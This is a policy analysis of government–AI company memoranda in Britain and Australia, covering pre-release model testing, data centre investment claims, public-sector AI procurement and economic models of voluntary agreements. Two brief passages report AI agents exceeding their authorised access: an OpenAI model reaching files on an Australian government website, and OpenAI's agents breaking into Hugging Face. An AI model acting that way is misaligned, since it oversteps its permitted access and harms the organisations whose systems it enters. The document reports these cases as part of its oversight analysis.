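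In Australia the memoranda could add more, since the country had no testing institute when the talks began. The government planned to spend A$29.9 million to set one up, and Australia belongs to an international network of safety institutes. A British minister told Parliament in January that Britain had coordinated this network since December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Australia can also draw on its May memorandum with Britain.

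The Australian institute appears to have published no evaluations, and neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has announced giving it an unreleased model. The institute may have held private exchanges of the kind described in the memoranda, but it has had only a few months to recruit people who can run serious tests. In the short term, Australia will probably learn more from British test results than from its own. Its arrangements also cover only some developers. The federal government had no memorandum with OpenAI when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

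### When companies withhold a model or share it late

#### The first months in Britain

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test models before and after release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, although Google DeepMind had given some. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Two months later Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. The delay therefore seems to have come at least partly from practical problems that both sides could solve.

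#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short safety document, called a model card, about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a campaign group, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the joint pledge it had accepted in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute had tested the model. But TIME reported that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

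Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as a release. Google treated the experimental version as a stage of development, so it saw no need for full documentation yet. Its critics pointed out that the public was already using the model. Under the pledge, companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain publicly how outsiders, including governments, take part in the assessment, but not to give the British institute every model before release. Giving the institute late access was therefore not a clear breach, but Google's late documentation is harder to reconcile with the promise of public transparency.

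Google's practice then seems to have improved. In January 2026 a parliamentarian cited the pre-release access Google had given to Gemini 3 and asked Narayan whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models it is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public knew about Gemini 3 but had no official list to judge the other companies against.

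#### The American request of September 2026

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the British institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September, although similar American bodies had received access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

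Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. A senior American official justified the request by saying that these are "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

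The request may not explain the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint presents Anthropic as having followed the request, but Business Standard says the company gave no explanation. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, but that the institute's "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

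That is a reasonable argument for not testing every minor update, but it works poorly for Mythos 5.1. In April the institute had found an earlier version of Mythos to be the most capable model at cyber attacks it had assessed, so a newer version was among those it had most reason to test.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Neither company appears to have said whether it has since given the institute the models it withheld.

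Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had promised the institute any models in its British memorandum, so neither departed from the wording. ITPro reported that the institute still spoke to Anthropic daily.

### Findings that stay private

Testers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed report on a jailbreak would help criminals until the company fixed the flaw, and a company would not share an unreleased model if a rival could read about its abilities. It is harder to justify secrecy about which models a government tested, what standard it applied and whether it found serious problems.

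In the United States, even the rules for testing are secret. Organisations on the left and right asked the administration to release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

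The British institute has published far more, but Parliament has struggled to question it. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members were away. De Zoete told Byrne by letter which recent models the institute had and had not received.

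Governments also need reports of incidents, because a model that behaves safely in laboratory tests can cause harm once customers connect it to their own systems. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. The British and Australian memoranda do not require this.

### Who can delay a release

The British institute cannot legally stop or delay a release. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government thought existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

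American testers do not have this power either. Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But on 26 June 2026 OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters. The company called this a temporary step while it worked with the administration on a broader framework.

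Two weeks earlier, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the administration had gone further and issued a directive restricting foreign nationals' access to the company's models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The government justified the directive on national security grounds, after a disagreement over a possible jailbreak.

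The directive relied on government authority that no testing agreement provides. OpenAI's delay was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Britain's institute had tested Fable before its release, but the British government had no comparable power to stop an American company from releasing or withdrawing it.

### Whether voluntary access is better than a legal right

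Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies will show more to an institute they trust than to a regulator that might punish them. There is some evidence for this. CAISI receives models with their safeguards removed, and British testers have worked with companies on weaknesses in unreleased products. If governments relied on a legal right to inspect models, companies might provide only the finished version and extensive documents, and bring lawyers to every meeting. Cooperation can also survive political disputes, as when Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was in court against other parts of the American government.

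However, an institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. No public evidence shows that the British institute has softened a finding, and its warning about Mythos was blunt. But the public can only judge the findings that the institute publishes. AP also notes that companies can limit the access of the private evaluation firms they have been promoting, or end the work altogether. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies choose their own evaluators as well.

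Non-binding agreements also let governments start testing quickly. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, six months after Sunak announced its creation, without waiting for a law. American legislators have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis but have not passed one. However, access can also come under threat quickly. In September 2026, a request from one American office threatened access that Britain had spent nearly three years building.

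Neither argument rules out a legal duty alongside voluntary cooperation. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make reviews before release compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers could still choose to give the testers more than the bill required.

A British law of this kind would not fully protect the institute from decisions made in the United States. The September request was not an order, so a company with a legal duty to Britain would have had a good reason to decline it. If the American government had issued an order, the company would have had to choose which government to obey, and it might have delayed the model's release in Britain or withheld it there.

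## What governments obtain on investment, data centres and public services

Investment usually gets more attention than safety testing when a government announces a memorandum. It is also easier to check later, because a data centre is a visible result. So far governments have obtained announcements of large investments and some useful commitments about how companies will build, but there is little evidence that a memorandum caused a company to build anything.

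### What Australia expects of data centres

Australia published its conditions for data centres shortly before it signed with Anthropic and Microsoft, and both companies accepted them in their memoranda. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) has five headings and applies to new or expanded developments, but not to small data centres that businesses run on their own premises.

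| Subject | What the government expects of operators | Evidence an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| National interest | Benefit the economy and local communities, protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions | Very little, since most security work is private |
| Energy | Secure new clean generation or storage to offset demand, pay a share of grid costs, use less power at peak times | Contracts with new wind, solar or battery projects |
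| Water | Use efficient cooling and, where possible, non-drinking water; pay a share of infrastructure costs | Regular public reports on water use |
| Jobs | Offer secure, well-paid work and apprenticeships, and plan training with unions and educators | Numbers of apprentices and trainees |
| Research and local capability | Give start-ups, researchers and not-for-profits computing power on favourable terms; base engineers in Australia | Published prices or access schemes |

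The government sets no figure under any heading, so each company has to decide how much is enough. For example, if an operator pays for a new solar farm that produces as much electricity in a year as its data centre uses, the data centre would still draw on coal and gas power at night. The government does not specify whether the solar farm "offsets" that demand. Microsoft says it has already matched its energy consumption with renewable energy, but that alone doesn't show that it paid for new wind or solar farms.

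The Australian government names no inspector to check whether operators meet its data centre expectations, and it sets no deadline or penalty. It asks operators for continuing public reports only on water. Its main sanction is that Commonwealth regulators will give priority to the proposals most closely aligned with the expectations, while energy-intensive proposals that fall short will lose priority. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* describes the expectations as not legally binding but as a direct influence on how regulators rank projects.

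Regulators would assess a company's alignment with the Commonwealth's expectations when it applies for approval, which is when it has most reason to make promises. Once the data centre opens, the company can no longer lose priority in the approval process. A developer that needs no Commonwealth approval has little to lose at any stage unless the states also adopt the expectations, as the government is working with them to do. The government has since announced plans for legal duties on data centres, partly because of gaps like these.

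The two companies have less to do under the expectations than their memoranda might suggest. The expectations cover Microsoft's existing sites only if the company expands them, which may be why ministers referred only to "future" operations. Anthropic does not yet build data centres in Australia, and most of the expectations concern companies that build or run them. If Anthropic rents space, its landlord would have to find the clean energy and publish the water reports.

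These rules will matter more as the industry grows. Data centres use about 2% of the electricity on Australia's grid, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Can Australia's grid keep pace with the data centre boom*. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, expects the industry to attract A$85 billion to A$135 billion within a decade, Pinsent Masons reported in March 2026 in *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*.

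### How to judge an investment announcement

Four questions help to separate a real gain from a good headline:

1. How much did the company announce, for what kind of spending and over what period?
2. How much of the sum comes from plans it had already announced?
3. Has it signed contracts that require it to spend the money?
4. How much of the spending would not have happened without the memorandum? This part is called additionality.

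On the day it signed its Australian memorandum, Microsoft announced A$25 billion of "capital and operational expenditure" by the end of 2029. It did not publish the split between capital items such as buildings and chips and running costs such as electricity and wages, so outsiders can't tell how much will add computing capacity. The company expects its Australian footprint to grow by more than 140%.

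It is also unclear whether Microsoft's A$25 billion includes training. Microsoft described its plan to train three million Australians as running "alongside" the infrastructure spending, but Satya Nadella included digital skills and cyber security in the total, and Ayres and Charlton said the investment would train workers.

In its earlier plan, from October 2023, Microsoft promised to invest A$5 billion over two years, expand from 20 sites to 29 and raise its computing capacity by about 250%. The 2026 memorandum describes Microsoft's further investment as "in addition to" that A$5 billion, so the company does not seem to have counted the old money twice. The new plan averages nearly A$7 billion a year, compared with A$2.5 billion under the old one, although the old figure may not include running costs.

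Microsoft says it has reached 29 sites, so it appears to have kept its 2023 promise. But in an April 2026 brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the A$5 billion "will grow" the company to 29 sites, as if the work were unfinished. The department also claimed that the investment would raise "national compute capacity" by 250%, although Microsoft had promised that increase only for its own capacity.

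Microsoft does not promise the A$25 billion in its memorandum with the Australian Government. It has probably signed contracts with builders and suppliers for some of the sum, but it hasn't published them. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, questioned the timetable, because approvals for new renewable energy projects take years and Microsoft has less than four.

The memorandum probably added little to the A$25 billion. Ministers were to sign it before Nadella told them the total, which they would have known if they had bargained for it. Officials had started discussing the text only about a week earlier, too late to shape a plan of that size. The forecast of up to A$135 billion for the whole industry came out before the signing, so investors already had reasons to spend heavily in Australia.

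The government may still have influenced the terms. Microsoft publicly committed to the data centre expectations, and might not have done so without the memorandum. Other Australian policies, such as the National AI Plan, may also have influenced its decision to invest, but their effect should not be attributed to the memorandum.

### The "multi-billion dollar deal" with Anthropic

On the day Anthropic signed its Australian memorandum, The Nightly reported that the company had "sealed a new multi-billion dollar deal" with the government. The article gives no sum, and its closest evidence for the claim is Anthropic's statement that it was "exploring investments in data center infrastructure and energy throughout the country".

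The Australian Government has ruled out any financial commitments in these arrangements, so the headline could mislead readers into thinking that taxpayers had agreed to pay Anthropic billions, or that Anthropic owed Australia billions in investment.

Anthropic had linked its investment to Australian copyright rules, so a decision to build was not close, and construction would need its own contracts and approvals. The reporter may have had good reason to expect large spending, since data centres for frontier AI cost billions, but an accurate headline would have mentioned a non-binding agreement and possible investment.

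In December 2025 Tim Ayres welcomed an "AUS$7bn boost" from OpenAI's planned data centre in Sydney with NEXTDC, according to TelecomTV's *OpenAI teams up down under for sovereign AI*. But the project rested on a memorandum between the two companies, which expected the site to open in late 2027.

### Stargate UK

In its July 2025 memorandum with Britain, OpenAI left open whether it would join any AI Growth Zone. Places across the country had submitted more than 200 bids to become zones, according to *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, the UK government's press release for the signing.

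Two months later, during Donald Trump's state visit, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with the chip maker NVIDIA and Nscale, a British data centre company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* presented the project as a follow-up to the memorandum. One of its sites would be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in a new Growth Zone in the North East. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 advanced chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Offtake here means renting computing capacity that someone else builds.

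OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The company said it would go ahead once regulation and energy prices made a long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reported that the company never took up the chips. At the time of the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission or started building new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

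People disagreed about why OpenAI stopped. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, accepted that energy costs and uncertainty over copyright were real concerns, but told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was also reducing its risks before selling shares to the public and might be pressing ministers for better terms. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright problems. Growth Zones were to offer cheaper energy from 2027, too late to help with a lease planned for early 2026.

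The project may never have been very firm. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited the main site before announcing it (Stan 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A Chinese news site's account of the same investigation (凤凰网 2026, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址*) adds that, according to unnamed insiders, government officials rushed Nscale and OpenAI into a partnership because they wanted a large announcement for Trump's visit. These claims need caution, especially as people close to a failed project have reasons to blame somebody else.

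The government had announced that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found through a freedom of information request that this was officials' estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no investor had committed the money. The blogger europeanpowell, who advised on the group's report, notes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. If developers build them, ministers may credit the zone, but it would have produced little additional investment.

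As of October 2026, OpenAI still said it was exploring Stargate UK, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. This is consistent with the memorandum, in which OpenAI did not promise to do more than explore.

The plan for Microsoft's supercomputer at Loughton, in Essex, was firmer at first. In the same round of announcements, Nscale called its arrangement with Microsoft a "commitment", while OpenAI would only explore one. The site was to hold 23,040 NVIDIA chips and serve Microsoft's cloud customers. But grid officials reportedly did not expect to connect it until the 2030s, and Microsoft ended its contract. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

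Microsoft's British head, Darren Hardman, told the Press Association that the company would still invest the £22 billion it had promised for 2025 to 2028, of which Loughton was "a small component" (LBC, *Microsoft still committed to £22bn UK investment despite data centre withdrawal*). If the total stays the same without a project of roughly £2 billion, Microsoft must plan to spend that money elsewhere in Britain. It has not publicly named a replacement, and a national total is hard to check without a list of projects.

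### From exploring AI to buying it

Memoranda also cover the use of AI in government, where companies have more to sell. Officials and a company might first choose a task, such as answering letters. A small group of staff then tries the product, and the company adapts it to the department's systems. If the trial goes well, the department buys more. Each step can be sensible, but by the end staff know one product, and a rival has to offer enough to cover the cost of switching.

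Anthropic signed its British memorandum before it worked on the GOV.UK assistant. OpenAI's models, by contrast, already supported several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI tools for British civil servants, when the company signed its memorandum. One of these tools, Consult, used GPT-4o to sort the public's answers to government consultations. The memorandum therefore wasn't how OpenAI entered Whitehall, though it may help the company expand there. Verdict reported that OpenAI kept talking to the government about AI in public services even after Stargate UK was paused.

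Australia's new five-year purchasing agreement with Microsoft began on 1 July 2026, ten weeks after the memorandum. The government had announced the agreement in February, before the memorandum, so the start date is not evidence that one led to the other. Anthropic and the Australian Government do not appear to have announced any purchase that followed from their plan to explore uses of AI in the public service.

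Governments can still get new products through existing contracts. Microsoft works with the Australian public service through its purchasing agreement. Information Age expects this to increase the government's use of the company's AI tools, and reported concerns that the wider announcement mainly promotes Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The government had already run a six-month trial of Copilot. A department may reasonably prefer an assistant that works with the Microsoft software it already has, but its choice then depends on an earlier purchase as well as on the assistant's quality.

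#### Whether rivals had the same chance

Australia's invitation to other firms is only for "leading" AI and technology companies, so a small Australian supplier may not qualify. The public also cannot see whether officials asked several companies to suggest uses for AI before starting work with one.

Microsoft's second Australian memorandum, signed in June 2026, also gave it a continuing strategic dialogue with the government, which most competitors lack. According to IDM, the subjects include the secure adoption of AI in government and "collaboration on policy and regulatory measures". Microsoft may have valuable advice on both, but it sells AI to the government and will have to follow the resulting policies.

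Officials could make competition fairer by publishing what they learn from a trial and letting other companies attempt the same task before the government buys. This would take extra time, which some trials would be too small to justify, but it makes more sense for a service that millions of people may use.

#### Dependence on one supplier

Microsoft supplies the Australian Government with office software and helps protect it from cyberattacks. Microsoft says that Cyber Shield, its joint programme with the country's signals intelligence agency, has secured more than 38,000 government accounts and found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company will extend the programme to more agencies. The government benefits from this work, and one supplier can often make its products work together better than several suppliers could.

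If one company provides a government's office software, security tools, AI assistant and training, officials have less bargaining power over the price of any of these, and the government finds it harder to leave. A fault at that company could also affect many departments at once.

Foreign governments are another source of risk. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American directive, any department that had built a service on that model alone would have had to switch or stop. Britain has partly reduced this risk by using models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies are American. Under Australia's June memorandum, Microsoft and the government aim to keep vital services "secure and under Australian control". That is a useful aim, but the contract for each service will determine who can move the data, how quickly and at whose expense.

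### What binds a company

Governments and public bodies have stronger tools than a memorandum. They can withhold something a company needs until it meets a condition, or penalise it afterwards.

| Tool | What the company gets | What the public side can require | If the company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Publicity and access to ministers | Only what the company chooses to promise | Criticism |
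| Planning permission | The right to build | Conditions on matters such as noise and design, and sometimes payments for local services | The planning authority can enforce the conditions |
| Grid connection | Electricity | Connection charges, technical standards, sometimes proof that the project is progressing | The network operator can delay or refuse the connection |
| Loan guarantee | Easier or cheaper borrowing | Conditions on the project and the loan | Depends on the contract, but may include loss of funding |
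| Supply contract | Payment | Standards of service, protection of data, help with moving to another supplier | The buyer can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract |

Each of these has a legal basis. An English council, for instance, can sign a planning agreement in which a developer promises to pay for roads or training, and can go to court if the developer doesn't. The council must also consider objections, which gives residents a formal part in the decision. At Loughton, the town council and residents raised concerns about power and water before the district council approved the project.

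Residents had much less access to ministers than businesses did. Spotlight on Corruption found that British ministers discussing data centres met 137 businesses, but only two community groups and one trade union, between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met both community groups after deciding to designate their areas as zones. The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, also wrote to the district council's chief executive to urge approval of the planning application at Loughton. Officers cited his letter when they granted permission.

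Planning permission does not oblige anyone to build a data centre, and a minister who signs a memorandum usually does not control the grid connection. Loughton had the council's approval and, for a time, a contract with Microsoft, but no power supply. Ministers who want data centres might achieve more by speeding up grid connections than by obtaining another statement of intent.

Public money can move a project further, but taxpayers then share the risk. In August 2026 Britain's National Wealth Fund gave a £202 million guarantee to support the expansion of a data centre in Lanarkshire, Scotland, and the construction of a second. The fund will cover some of the lenders' losses if the developer, DataVita, can't repay. The guarantee helped DataVita secure a £300 million package from banks and other lenders, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*.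 Unlike OpenAI's exploratory plan, the package has named lenders and a stated sum, though the government's figure of 3,400 jobs is still a forecast.

Governments can also attach conditions to cheaper forms of help. In November 2026 Dan Tomlinson, Britain's growth minister, said that data centres would have to invest in local communities and create jobs to receive government support, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. Such a condition would work best if the terms of the support included it, with numerical targets and deadlines.

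Australia's strongest leverage over Microsoft is probably its own spending on the company's products. The best time to use it was before the government agreed to the next five-year purchase, when officials could have asked for firm terms on switching suppliers or on the price of AI tools, but the public can't tell whether they did.

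## Why companies keep or break promises that no court enforces

A company that ignores a memorandum pays no damages or fines, yet many companies do at least part of what they promise. Economists who studied agreements between governments and polluters in the 1990s argued that a company keeps a costly promise when it expects that a law would cost it more.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection*, modelled a regulator who bargains with one company over how much pollution it will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. Segerson and Miceli published the work as a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in 1998.

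The legislative threat is the chance, as the company sees it, that a law will follow if voluntary promises fail. If that chance is p and the law would cost the company C, a company that refuses to cooperate loses p × C on average, so it should accept any agreement that costs it that much or less. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company faces this threat if it won't sign. The same reasoning applies to a company that has already signed, provided the government would return to legislating if the company broke its word.

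Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and p is 0.3. A promise is then worth keeping if it costs $30 million or less. If an election or a change of policy cuts p to 0.05, the limit drops to $5 million. The company would then save money by breaking promises that cost between $5 million and $30 million, which were worth keeping before.

Segerson and Miceli found that, for a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law would produce 100 units of clean air and has a 30% chance of passing. A government that waits for the law gets 30 units on average. The company might supply 30 units at a cost of 15, because it can start with its cheapest measures and choose its own methods. The government then gets 30 units for certain, and the company pays half its expected loss from the law.

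At a p of 0.05, a government that waits can expect only 5 units, so it might sign for 6. Both sides would be better off, although the company would have given up very little. Segerson and Miceli also found that if p is high enough, an agreement can reach the level of pollution control that is best for society, but won't necessarily do so.

### What the rule leaves out

The p × C rule is too simple to predict how an AI company will behave. The invented figures below, which keep C at 100, show some of the complications.

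| Situation | Calculation | Highest cost at which a promise is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| A breach creates a 30% chance of a law | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| The chance falls to 5% | 0.05 × 100 | 5 |
| The chance is 30% after a breach, but 10% even if the company keeps its promise | (0.3 − 0.1) × 100 | 20 |
| Outsiders notice only half of all breaches | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 | 15 |
| Six companies promise the same thing, and a breach by one adds only 4 points to the chance | 0.04 × 100 | 4 |

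A government can't react to a breach it doesn't notice. Outsiders would struggle to identify a breach of most paragraphs in Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, so the threat of a law does little to ensure that those paragraphs are followed.

The last row describes free-riding. If six companies sign a pledge and one quietly ignores it, the pledge may still look successful, and the company that ignored it benefits from the absence of a law without keeping its promise. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some companies still have a reason to take part even though the rest gain from their effort.

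A memorandum involves one company, so it resembles the 1998 model, which Segerson and Wu (2006) describe as the simpler case of a regulator negotiating with an individual firm. But an AI law would normally apply to the whole industry, so Anthropic could keep every promise it made to Australia and still face a law because of something OpenAI did. This reduces what Anthropic gains by keeping its promises.

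Companies can also lobby to lower p, the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models that chance as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. Suppose a company could cut p from 0.3 to 0.05 by spending 8 on lobbying. Its total expected cost would be 13 (8 for lobbying and 5 for the remaining chance of a law), so it would rather lobby than keep a promise that costs 20. Glachant nevertheless concluded that the contest leads to an agreement that leaves society better off. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen 1997), however, could not rule out agreements that raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

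Some companies, including Anthropic, want a law or say they do. If a law would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, C could be small or even negative for Anthropic, and the threat of legislation would give it no reason to keep a promise.

Nobody can measure p precisely, but it is often clear whether it is rising or falling. Australia's decision in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws lowered the threat just as ministers were negotiating memoranda. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in the United States, President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. On the p × C rule alone, companies in both countries had reason to keep only the promises that cost them little.

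### Reputation, staff, investors and customers

A broken promise can damage a company's reputation if people hear about it and care. Campaigners therefore need facts they can easily explain. Since 2015, Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecoms companies on how well they respect users' rights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a researcher who interviewed companies and civil society groups about the 2018 index and found that it had given campaigners clear, newsworthy material. The criticism of Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro may be one reason British testers received Google's next major model before release, but Google has not said so.

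Staff can object from inside, and frontier developers compete hard for skilled people, but managers can still ignore them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier. The warnings didn't prevent the break-in, but they later became public and made the company's conduct harder to defend.

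Investors want a company to release products quickly, but they also dislike lawsuits. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering, Duball reports. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. A company that has to describe its legal risks to shareholders has a reason to avoid safety promises it can't keep, but it can do that by promising less.

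Governments are also large customers. Microsoft's sales to the Australian Government are worth far more than any fine its memorandum could plausibly have carried. However, the Australian memoranda rule out any preference in procurement, which removes the most obvious reward for keeping promises. Officials could instead put safety requirements into a tender, where they would apply to every bidder.

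Anthropic lost a customer in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon because it kept to its own limits on military use of Claude. The prospect of government work can therefore also push a company away from its safety promises.

### How companies have kept joint pledges

#### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

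Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Joined | Score |
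|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

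The average was 53%. Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 36.7%, but the averages they report add up only if it scored 50%.

These scores measure only public evidence of what companies did. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Yet the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

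Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising. All but Apple described uses for which their models are unsuitable. The average score on weight security was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The p × C rule would predict roughly this pattern, since security is expensive and outsiders can't see it. But companies also have good reasons to say little about security, so some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy.

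Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Those scores can't be due to companies keeping their reward schemes secret, because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government, both through their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. On that indicator, individual agreements produced evidence where the joint pledge alone had not.

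The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies scored 41%. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than those who joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed their behavior, because they might have done the same without it.

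The study also can't show whether companies did less once they had less to fear, because the evidence that Wang and colleagues collected ends three weeks before the change of government. President Biden's administration had presented the commitments alongside a promise of further action, and Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, which weakened the threat behind the commitments, although nobody formally cancelled them.

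#### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company will test for and how it will respond. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one by then. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. Some of the other signatories appear to have missed the deadline.

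Wang and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum helped by publishing technical reports on how to implement such frameworks. But a company can publish a framework on time and then follow it loosely. Under the Seoul text, nobody is responsible for settling disputes such as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

#### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls over their models, hire an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to examine the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

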